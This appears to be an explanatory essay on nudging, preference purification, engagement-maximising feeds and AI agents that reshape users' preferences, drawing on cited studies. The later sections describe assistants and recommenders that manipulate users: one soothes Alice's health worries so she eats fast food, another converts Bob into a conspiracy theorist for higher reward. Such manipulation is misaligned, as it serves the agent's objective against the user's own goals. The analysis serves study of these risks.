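Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have underlying preferences for purification to recover. They discuss an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they already owned it and $3.12 if choosing between the mug and money. The gap seems irrational, but we can't infer from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Purification assumes that better reasoning would produce a single valuation.

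To test this, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has the tastes and feelings of an ordinary man called Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's willpower and knowledge of every published fact. In a cafeteria, Joe takes either the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which matters more, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does. He breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can depend on the layout too.

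If a rational person must always have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that Joe had this invented ranking all along. They call the idea they are criticising the "inner rational agent" ("agent" here in the philosophers' sense of someone who acts). On this idea, a person is a faultless chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, but nobody has explained how the faultless chooser is supposed to think.

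They accept that people make mistakes. Households often pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, and we can fairly assume they would rather pay less. Similarly, if two delivery services offer the same burger at different prices, the agent can pick the cheaper one without a theory of the user's true self. Price doesn't settle the choice between the burger and the grain bowl, because they are different meals with no common scale for comparing them.

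In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) accepts most of this criticism but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives it. On her reading, a person starts with desires about features of the options, such as taste, cost and health, and combines them into a preference only when she has to choose. If her desires are too vague to settle the choice, she can combine them one way on Monday and another on Tuesday without being wrong on either day. Which dinner is better for her is then indeterminate. Her choices count as mistakes only when they rest on false beliefs about the options, as when she orders the bowl because she wrongly thinks it contains chicken.

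Thoma's test gives the agent a clear duty to correct misunderstandings, and no reason to prefer either the bowl or the burger as the default. But it is hard to apply to people like Ted. A smoker who gives in on some days and not on others also makes conflicting choices, and he knows what a cigarette is. Under the test, his smoking would count as one acceptable way of weighing his desires, but he regards it as a failure.

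### Asking whether she would do it again

Ferreira proposes letting people sort their own choices. A choice is "confirmed" if, at the time of the evaluation, the person would want herself to make it again in the same situation. An observer can find out by asking what she would now want herself to choose, rather than what she thinks she would choose. Ted, for example, might expect to smoke tomorrow but wish that he wouldn't.

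In Ferreira's example, Norah picks an apple when she chooses her snack a week ahead, but takes a Snickers bar when the time comes. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't rank the two. A method that counts only choices made after careful deliberation would probably favour the apple, on the theory that people are more impulsive when the food is in front of them. Afterwards, Norah says she would want to make the Snickers choice again, but not the apple choice. Ferreira concludes that the Snickers is better for Norah by her current judgement.

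The dinner agent could easily ask such a question the next morning. The user might confirm her Friday burgers and disown the ones from the rest of the week, which would be more useful than either her January remark or her order history. But disowning a choice doesn't mean that its opposite is better. Ferreira says the observer should stay neutral about whether smoking or not smoking is better for a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke. A government that stays neutral shouldn't ban smoking, but it could offer free help with quitting, or direct its nudges only at smokers who want to stop. Similarly, the dinner agent could suggest alternatives on the nights she regrets but not on Fridays.

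The reliability of the user's answers depends on when she gives them. Ferreira describes a day when Norah, after a night of heavy drinking, does not want to go to the theatre. Her reluctance justifies not inviting her that day, but not the week after. Similarly, a user who feels slightly sick at breakfast may regret a burger that she would be glad of by evening. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Ferreira recommends asking under "favourable conditions", for example by giving people relevant information, presenting the question in several ways and reminding them of later consequences. The operator would control all of this, and could learn to ask about burgers on the morning after the user eats one and never to ask about noodles.

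Asking Mary to confirm her choice of health plan doesn't help either, because she would confirm the cheap plan in one world and the expensive plan in the other.

### Rules of thumb and known mistakes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman endorsed purified preferences in a 2012 book, which Infante and colleagues criticised among other works. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, rejects that view. He describes a friend, a borderline diabetic, who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse one night and regrets it the next morning, though she knew when she ate it what was in it and what it might do to her. Her regret may express who she really is, or she may really be "a repressed epicure", and a policymaker has no way to tell which. Hausman adds that, if people construct many of their preferences on the spot, there may be no purer underlying ranking.

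He relies instead on rules of thumb about what is good for people, which hold widely but not for everyone. Moving the salads to the front of a cafeteria will do little harm and will probably benefit many customers, though nobody can know whether it will benefit a particular one. Under this approach, the dinner agent should put the grain bowl first.

The drawback is that the standard no longer comes from the user. *Behavioral welfare economics* identifies a weakness in each of the main theories of welfare that might supply a standard instead. Theories based on pleasure leave out other things that people reasonably care about, theories based on preferences give too little weight to bias, and lists of objective goods understate how much people differ. This last weakness weighs against a fixed rule about grain bowls. Rules of thumb suit a cafeteria manager who serves hundreds of strangers, but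 a personal agent might know that its user is underweight or had salad for lunch, and it would be strange to ignore that because a rule is right for most people.

Barnes (2024), in *Repudiated Preferences*, thinks that Hausman gave up on preferences too soon. She separates the question of which preferences would give a person the best life if satisfied from the question of which preferences a nudge may serve without objectionable paternalism. We can answer the second without first answering the first, because people often know what they don't want before they know what they do want.

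A person's "repudiated preference" is one she believes won't make her life go better if she satisfies it. Barnes looks for evidence of such preferences in the nudges people use on themselves. Someone who throws away a packet of cigarettes he has just bought shows that he rejects his wish to smoke, but not what he wants instead. Barnes describes the goal as "a direction, not an endpoint" for the many people who switch to vaping, come to regret that too, and still don't want to go back to cigarettes.

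If a user says "I want to eat better" and means it, that is evidence against ordering a burger every night, even though she didn't mention grain bowls. The AI agent can act on that evidence without knowing her complete ranking of dinners, so it still has some guidance despite the failure to find an inner rational agent.

Partial knowledge may not be enough, because the agent still has to put something in the basket. Barnes accepts that it is difficult to nudge people away from one thing without nudging them towards another. If the agent knows only that the user doesn't want a burger, it could still choose the noodle bar that pays a commission. Asking her to name two or three weekday dinners she would be happy to receive could partly solve this. Barnes also suggests that people could register the preferences they reject, much as gamblers in most US states can sign up to have casinos turn them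 away. She is open to inferring rejected preferences from personal data, such as searches for help with quitting smoking. That would be riskier, since people may search out of curiosity or for a friend.

### The charge of paternalism

In all of these approaches, someone other than the user decides how to steer her for her own good. Hausman and Welch, in a 2010 paper that Infante and colleagues discuss, object that nudges such as defaults reduce people's control over their own evaluations and choices. An agent that tells the user how much salt is in the burger is trying to persuade her, but one that puts the bowl in the basket because it expects her not to bother changing it is relying on her inertia.

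Thaler and Sunstein reply that paternalism is unavoidable. In their example, the director of a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter, and whatever is at the front sells more. She could arrange the food as she thinks best for the customers, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein think the second plan makes no sense, because customers whose choices depend on the arrangement have no settled preferences for her to follow. They conclude that the only reasonable course is to do what is best for the customers.

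This shows that influence is unavoidable, which is a weaker conclusion than that paternalism is. A director who puts the soup at the front because the socket is there affects what people eat, but she isn't being paternalistic. Infante and colleagues also point out that the argument begins with customers whose preferences depend on the arrangement, but then relies on them having underlying preferences that don't, so that the director can make them better off as judged by themselves. If they have such preferences, she could try to follow them, although that plan was supposed to make no sense. If they don't, she can't use their own judgement to decide what to put at the front.

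The need for some default also doesn't justify every kind of nudge. The dinner agent has to put one restaurant first, but it can do that without moving the burger to the fourth screen or mentioning heart disease whenever the user scrolls towards it.

Sunstein says that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild form of paternalism, and that the "as judged by themselves" standard exists to keep it in check. He compares this to a satnav, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to her. Thoma asks why, if we respect people's judgement about their goals even when they are wrong, we should not also respect their judgement about how to reach them. Dinner can also be both a means and an end, since the burger may be a poor way to stay healthy and still be exactly what the user wants from the evening.

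Barnes also argues that later approval may not make up for what a nudge took away. She imagines a schoolboy who likes tinkering with electronics and would have become an electrician, but whose school nudges every pupil towards university. He goes and is glad he did, but Barnes thinks the school still interfered with his freedom to plan his own life. She adds in a note that we accept this sort of influence from family and friends, and have good reason to mind it more from governments. A personal agent falls somewhere between the two, because the user chose it and can dismiss it, but strangers at a company set its goal.

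The objection is weakest when the nudge is the user's own idea. If she tells the agent to leave burgers out of its weekday suggestions, it is carrying out her plan by doing so, even if she later complains. She should still be able to change her mind, and some ways of allowing that are less paternalistic than others. Ferreira prefers cooling-off periods after a decision, like the three days US buyers have to cancel a door-to-door sale, to compulsory waiting periods before one. Cooling-off periods give people an extra option instead of temporarily removing one. For the dinner agent, that would mean letting her cancel or swap an order for a few minutes after it goes through, rather than making her wait ten minutes before she can order a burger.

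## How maximising engagement can leave users worse off

An operator that doesn't want to decide what is good for its users can instead measure how much they use its service and have the agent increase that, since people tend to spend time on things they like. Companies call this measure engagement, and it includes clicks, watch time, session length and return visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. The agent estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch or answer each post, and puts the posts with the most predicted engagement at the top.

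Maximising engagement also benefits operators that earn money from attention, which is one reason people distrust it. But it can fail users even when nobody is trying to profit from them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model of a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, while the guest hopes that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

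### A platform that means well

Suppose the dinner agent offers its user a feed of short food videos to watch while she waits for her order. In the model, two parts of her share control over when she stops watching. One is impulsive and reacts only to the video in front of her. The other looks ahead and knows what she wants from the session. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, and they count only what system 2 values as the user's utility, which is the model's measure of her welfare. Four numbers describe the situation:

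- *v* is the average value of a video to her while she still wants to be watching;
- *W* is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere;
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more;
- *p* is the chance that a video sets off an impulse to watch the next one, whether or not she wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with snacks.

A session has two phases. In the first, she still wants to watch. After each video, she has had enough with probability 1 − *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Each video gives her *v*, and she gives up *W* to watch it, so the phase is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*).

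In the second phase, she has had enough but impulse may keep her there. She watches one unwanted video with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which makes *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted videos on average. They are worth nothing to her and each costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

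The user can foresee all this, and she won't open the feed if her expected utility is negative. Let *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, and suppose the platform tries increasingly compulsive videos that are otherwise no better or worse.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Her expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 videos |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 videos |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 videos |
| 5/6 | 0 | 10 videos |
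| Above 5/6 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 videos |

The platform can observe only the session length in the last column. Each change looks like an improvement until the average session drops from ten videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this drop to going "cold turkey", as when a heavy user announces that she is deleting her account. They prove that if only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest at the point where the user's utility is exactly zero. Even a platform that wanted only to please the user would therefore eliminate her net benefit if it maximised session length.

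A real operator would see a more gradual decline, because people's time is worth different amounts. With the same videos, a user whose time is worth 1.2 would leave once *p* passed about 0.77. The operator would then see fewer visitors and longer sessions among those who remained. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that operators watch for this combination, which they could miss if they tracked only average session length.

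Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, since the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose that *v* = 2 + *p*. Her utility then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55, and sessions lengthen to about six videos. Up to that point, the platform is right to treat longer sessions as a success. But sessions keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.9, when she watches 14 or 15 videos on average and her utility has fallen to zero.

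### Better content or more compulsive content

If her sessions average five videos, the platform could raise the average to ten in two ways. It could find videos that hold her interest for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise her utility from 5 to 10. Or it could raise *p* from 0 to 5/6, which would lower her utility to zero.

Collecting more session data doesn't solve this. Suppose two feeds have videos worth 4 each to the user. In the first, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, and in the second the values are swapped. Sessions average six videos on both feeds, and the proportion of sessions of each length is also the same, because swapping the values only swaps the time she spends watching by choice with the time she spends watching on impulse. Yet the first feed is worth 14 to her and the second is worth 2. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general version of this problem, which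 is that the same behaviour fits very different accounts of what someone wants.

An operator can learn more by changing the feed or surveying users. If it inserts a suggested break and many users leave at once, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. If users report that their satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. These tests assume things about how breaks and autoplay affect people that the operator can't learn from usage data alone.

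The length of a shortlist raises the same issue. In an extension of the model, the user chooses her next video from several thumbnails. A longer list is more likely to include something she values, but also something that tempts her. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of setting off her impulsive side, at least one will do so 27% of the time with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. It can also be lower, because a user wary of getting drawn in may become choosier when the list is long.

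### When longer use is a good sign

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose *p* never exceeds some small number *a*, and *v* always stays within *b* of a typical value *v*₀. Then a platform that maximises engagement costs the user at most

2*bT* + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*)

compared with the content that is best for her, where *T* is the average session length with that best content. If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, *v*₀ is 2 and *T* is 5, she loses at most about 0.6, when the best she could get is about 5.

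The condition about equal value matters because people can use a product for longer without getting more value from it, even when they aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need one short video, but a platform could offer a ten-part series instead. In the model, ten videos worth 1.2 each give her a utility of 2, while five videos worth 2 each give her 5. Similarly, a dinner agent that asked ten questions before every order would record longer conversations than one that asked two. In this model, maximising engagement can leave users worse off only when content is compulsive or long-winded.

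The model's definition of welfare is open to dispute because it treats the forward-looking part of the user as the real one and gives no weight to the other part's pleasure. Infante and colleagues' objection to the inner rational agent applies here too, and Hausman might say that someone who stays up watching food videos is a repressed epicure. The model also assumes that tastes don't change and that the user correctly predicts how much she will get out of a visit. If she regularly underestimates how long she will stay, she could keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off, an outcome worse than any in the table.

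### Twitter's ranking in early 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter, now X, to measure how far its engagement-based ranking departs from what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Users choose whom to follow, so the difference between the two lists shows what the ranking adds to their own choices.

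Participants then saw all these tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For each political tweet, they also judged its leaning and whether its author was hostile to the participant's political opponents, and said how it made them feel about each side. The table gives differences in units of standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

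| Participants' ratings | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
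| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked to those in the chronological list. But the political tweets it picked expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (+0.75 SD), and people wanted to see them less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking. If the ranking had only found the political tweets that users would have picked for themselves, they should have rated its choices higher.

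Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility to the reader's own side fell, while hostility to the other side stayed about as common. People asked what they want to see may therefore choose a more one-sided feed than an engagement ranking would give them.

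When a person rated several tweets equally, Milli and colleagues broke the tie in favour of those without hostility to the other political side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side, but it also introduced an aim that the users hadn't asked for.

There were only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so few may have been civil tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas users normally scroll past most of them. The audit also compared engagement with stated preferences, not with welfare. Someone might say she doesn't want to see angry tweets about a war but later be glad she knew about it.

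### Newer tests of what people want from a feed

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) later looked for the same gap among young adults. In late 2024, they gave US participants aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they had not reacted to such posts any more often than to the others.

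Kim and colleagues wanted to know how people explain this gap, so they left out four people who didn't show it. This means we can't use the final sample of 20 to estimate how common the gap is. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. A participant met it by reacting to a low-quality post and then giving that kind of post one coin or none. With ten coins for eight posts, many posts were bound to get that few.

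In interviews, each participant arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for a fictional young person. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants put more trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds leaned left on average while the engagement ranking leaned right, but both mixed sources from the two sides to a similar degree. On Twitter, by contrast, ranking by stated preference had cut tweets from the other side. The results may differ because people think more about balance when they choose for somebody else. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, which makes it a crude approximation of a personalised feed.

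*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports on feeds built from interviews in which people described what they wanted to see. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in these feeds and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% for a baseline feed. People who had been interviewed also rated every feed lower than people who hadn't, perhaps because the interview had made them think harder about what they wanted. An agent that asks its user about her tastes may therefore make her harder to please.

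A much larger randomised test replaced engagement rankings with ones that researchers expected to benefit society, rather than ones based on users' stated preferences. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people either to keep their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to have a browser extension change them in one of five ways, for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One version moved posts up for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and down for insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets.

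Taken together, the alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. An operator can therefore change its ranking substantially without losing much engagement, and X's own ranking apparently did not maximise the time desktop users spent there.

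Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.04 SD), and Stray and colleagues found no effect on their well-being. The worst ratings came from people whose feeds had added either news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Both rankings brought in posts from accounts people didn't follow, possibly in place of ones they valued. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a ranking will be better for users just because it doesn't maximise engagement.

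### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

An operator could also keep its engagement ranking and add a nudge against overuse. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried this in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied 200,000 users, half of whom the platform had randomly assigned to the campaign.

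The platform's agent scores each video by predicting how long the user will watch it and whether she will like or share it. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the agent added a fixed bonus to the reminders' scores for each user in the campaign until one reminder had appeared in her feed. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of what anyone saw.

Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18% of the campaign group had a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2% of the control group. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate that night-time use nearly doubled among people whose feeds had a reminder because of the bonus. The campaign lasted about a week, but eight weeks later the group's night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

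Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the agent. Before the campaign, some users had rarely seen celebrity videos, so the agent had little chance to learn whether they liked them. When the reminders appeared, these users responded well to the celebrities, and the agent updated its estimate of their tastes accordingly. In the weeks after the campaign, their feeds contained relatively more videos about gaming, anime and sport, and fewer about books, cars and current affairs. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity content gained the most.

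This evidence is indirect, because people who stay up later may also watch different things for other reasons. Still, a reminder that only amused or annoyed people for one night would be unlikely to change their feeds for two months.

Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as better matching, since the agent discovered a demand it had been failing to meet. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that would mean a higher *v* or *q*. But a higher *p* would also keep people watching at three in the morning, and the experiment's main outcomes all measure either use or what the feed contained. Even if the agent had learned to satisfy a real wish for celebrity videos, it did so at hours when the platform itself was presenting use as unhealthy and telling people to sleep.

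A dinner agent trained on engagement could make the same mistake. Suppose the user watches a television chef's tip about cooking at home to the end. The agent might learn that she likes the chef, and then show her the chef's burger adverts.

### What it costs users to steer the feed

Users might be able to train the agent themselves by ignoring what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) worked out how far ahead a user has to think for this to be worthwhile. In one example, someone opens a music app at work to listen to calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. An agent that maximises engagement will play the singer unless she trains it not to.

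In Shirali's model, the user's reflective side decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. Tempting content has some value to her each time she engages with it, but less than the content she really wants. The agent offers tempting content by default because of how other users have behaved. She can show the agent that she differs from those users by refusing it, but she gets no value while she refuses.

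Suppose one refusal is enough. If she always accepts, she gets *r*ₐ now and every time after that. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and *r*ᵦ every time after that. She counts each later item as worth only a fraction *γ* of the one before it, so accepting is worth *r*ₐ/(1 − *γ*) in total and refusing is worth *γr*ᵦ/(1 − *γ*). Refusing is better if *γ* is greater than *r*ₐ/*r*ᵦ. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly the number of items ahead that she takes into account:

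1/(1 − *γ*) > *r*ᵦ/(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 5, she needs to look only two items ahead. That rises to five items if the singer is worth 8, and ten if the singer is worth 9. A user with a shorter horizon will accept whatever the agent plays and keep getting what suits the agent's objective. Shirali calls the required horizon the "burden of alignment". It falls hardest on people who struggle to give up something now for a later benefit, who are also the most likely to need a different feed.

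A button for showing disinterest can reduce the burden, even if it takes some effort to use, because the user can make her wishes clear without giving up all of the tempting content in the meantime. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her, the singer is worth 8 and holds her attention twice as long, and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1. The horizon she needs then falls from 5 items to 3.5. But people may not press the button, since Cunningham and colleagues report that users often make little use of the controls platforms give them.

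In Shirali's model, the user knows exactly what each kind of content is worth to her, and the agent interprets her refusals perfectly. Real users have to guess how an agent will interpret what they do. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought a flood of similar ones. Refusing an agent that acts for the user can also be a bigger sacrifice than skipping a song. To teach the dinner agent that she doesn't want burgers, a user might have to turn one down when she is hungry and has nothing else in the house.

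The model also covers chatbots. An engineer who wants a quick answer is better off with a short conversation, but an agent that maximises engagement would gain from a long one. Shirali adds the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming what they say, which may delay their progress.

### The case for engagement

Engagement data has advantages over alternatives such as surveys. Users produce it constantly without being asked, while surveys reach only a small share of users and posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that survey answers are noisy and that frequent questions annoy people. Operators can train a model to predict how people who weren't surveyed would have answered, but the predictions may be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for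 about 4% of the variation.

Engagement is also harder for a user to fake than a survey answer, because she can say she wants more science documentaries without spending an hour watching one. The participants who gave their coins to reputable news sources may have been describing the people they would like to be. However, people who publish content can exploit engagement. In 2019, Facebook found that foreigners, mostly from Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for groups such as Black and Christian Americans. The operators mainly copied posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

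There is good evidence that engagement-based feeds keep people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users who had a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. The normal feeds in these comparisons also took account of the quality of posts, so we can't attribute the differences to engagement ranking alone. Still, someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, as the researcher Jonathan Stray argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*.

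Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this argument up to a point. A user who can judge what a visit is worth won't keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off, but she will return to one that does her very little good. In the earlier example, at a moreishness of 0.8, she visits every time and gets a utility of 1, whereas the same videos without the compulsion would have given her 5. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier.

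Engagement is a better guide over years than over weeks. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality checks from its ranking, including those against clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

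Long-term use is still an odd target for an agent meant to save its user trouble. If the dinner agent helped her learn to cook, she might stop needing it on weekdays, and the operator would record that as a loss.

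## When the agent changes the preferences it is judged by

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's tastes stay the same however many videos she watches. Real tastes change, and an agent that someone uses every day may help to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food.

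So far, Alice is in much the same position as the dinner user with her January remark. But suppose her assistant also helped change her mind. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified. The assistant did well if we judge it by her final preferences, but it manipulated her if we judge it by her original ones.

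Engineers have methods for serving users whose tastes change on their own. *PEARL* (2026) tested one on simulated users, 75% of whom gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds. The system explored more while tastes were changing, and by the tenth round it was 3.6 points ahead of one that always picked what looked best. But these users' tastes changed on a fixed schedule, whatever the system showed them, whereas Alice's assistant can affect which preferences it will later have to satisfy.

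### A model in which the user can change

Researchers often use a Markov decision process to model an agent that acts over many steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function scores the step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total score. The reward function itself is fixed.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their "dynamic reward" version has five parts:

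- *S*, the possible states of the world, such as what is in the fridge;
- *Θ*, the user's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how she scores things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- *A*, the actions the agent can take;
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the user from *θ* to *θ*′;
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*), the score that the user gives this step when her cognitive state is *θ*.

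The same step can now have several scores. Alice scores a fast-food delivery differently in her first cognitive state than in her last. The model doesn't specify which scores to add into the total, so the developer has to choose.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a programmer can't avoid the decision by treating Alice's cognitive state as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that takes it into account, because this only leaves the decision implicit. The obvious function scores each step by her cognitive state at that step, which is already one of the possible answers, and not a very good one.

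They define influence by comparison with an agent that does nothing. Let *π*₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. Another policy, *π*, influences the user if it changes how her cognitive states are likely to develop:

*P*(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂, … | *π*) ≠ *P*(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂, … | *π*₀)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the user. This broad definition includes good teaching and changes that the agent causes as a side effect.

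### How far ahead the agent looks

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose agent can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. His scores are:

| | Agent does nothing | Agent shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

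Suppose the agent adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. The first conspiracy theory gets −100, because Bob still has his original preferences when the agent shows it. Each later one gets +100. Over *h* steps, always showing them earns 100*h* − 200, and never showing them earns 10*h*.

| Steps the agent plans for | Never | Always |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
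| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An agent that plans for one or two steps leaves Bob alone, and one that plans for three or more converts him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite settings without randomness, in which the user has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first once the agent has switched her to the second. Let *r*₁ be the best average score per step that the agent can get without ever switching her, and *r*₂ an average that it can get after switching her. If *r*₂ is greater than *r*₁, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the scores she gives at the time will switch her.

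The proof depends on the cost of switching her being paid only once. If it takes *k* steps and costs *C* in total, the agent's net gain over *h* steps is roughly

(*r*₂ − *r*₁)(*h* − *k*) − *C*

and this becomes positive if *h* is large enough. For Bob, the switch takes one step and costs 110, since he gives −100 instead of +10, and the agent then gains 90 per step. The gain is positive once *h* passes about 2.2. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the agent stops, but the sum works in the same way.) It applies equally to changes that most people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy cooking.

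Limiting agents to planning one step ahead can create other incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who trusts her feed scores a news story at 3 and a clickbait story at 5. After one piece of clickbait she is disillusioned, and from then on scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 5 + 9 = 14 and showing only news earns 30, so an agent that always looks ten steps ahead will keep choosing news. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

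Lengthening the agent's horizon to get rid of clickbait could also let it discover slower strategies, such as making users addicted. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a hypothetical, and say it is still unclear whether real recommender systems find such harmful strategies.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead an agent looks. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the whole session would last. It considered only one choice at a time, but it learned to make these predictions from sessions that earlier versions had shaped. If the operator keeps retraining such a system on its own results, each version improves on the last, and under idealised conditions the system ends up with the same policy as an agent that plans the whole session.

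### Eight candidate objectives

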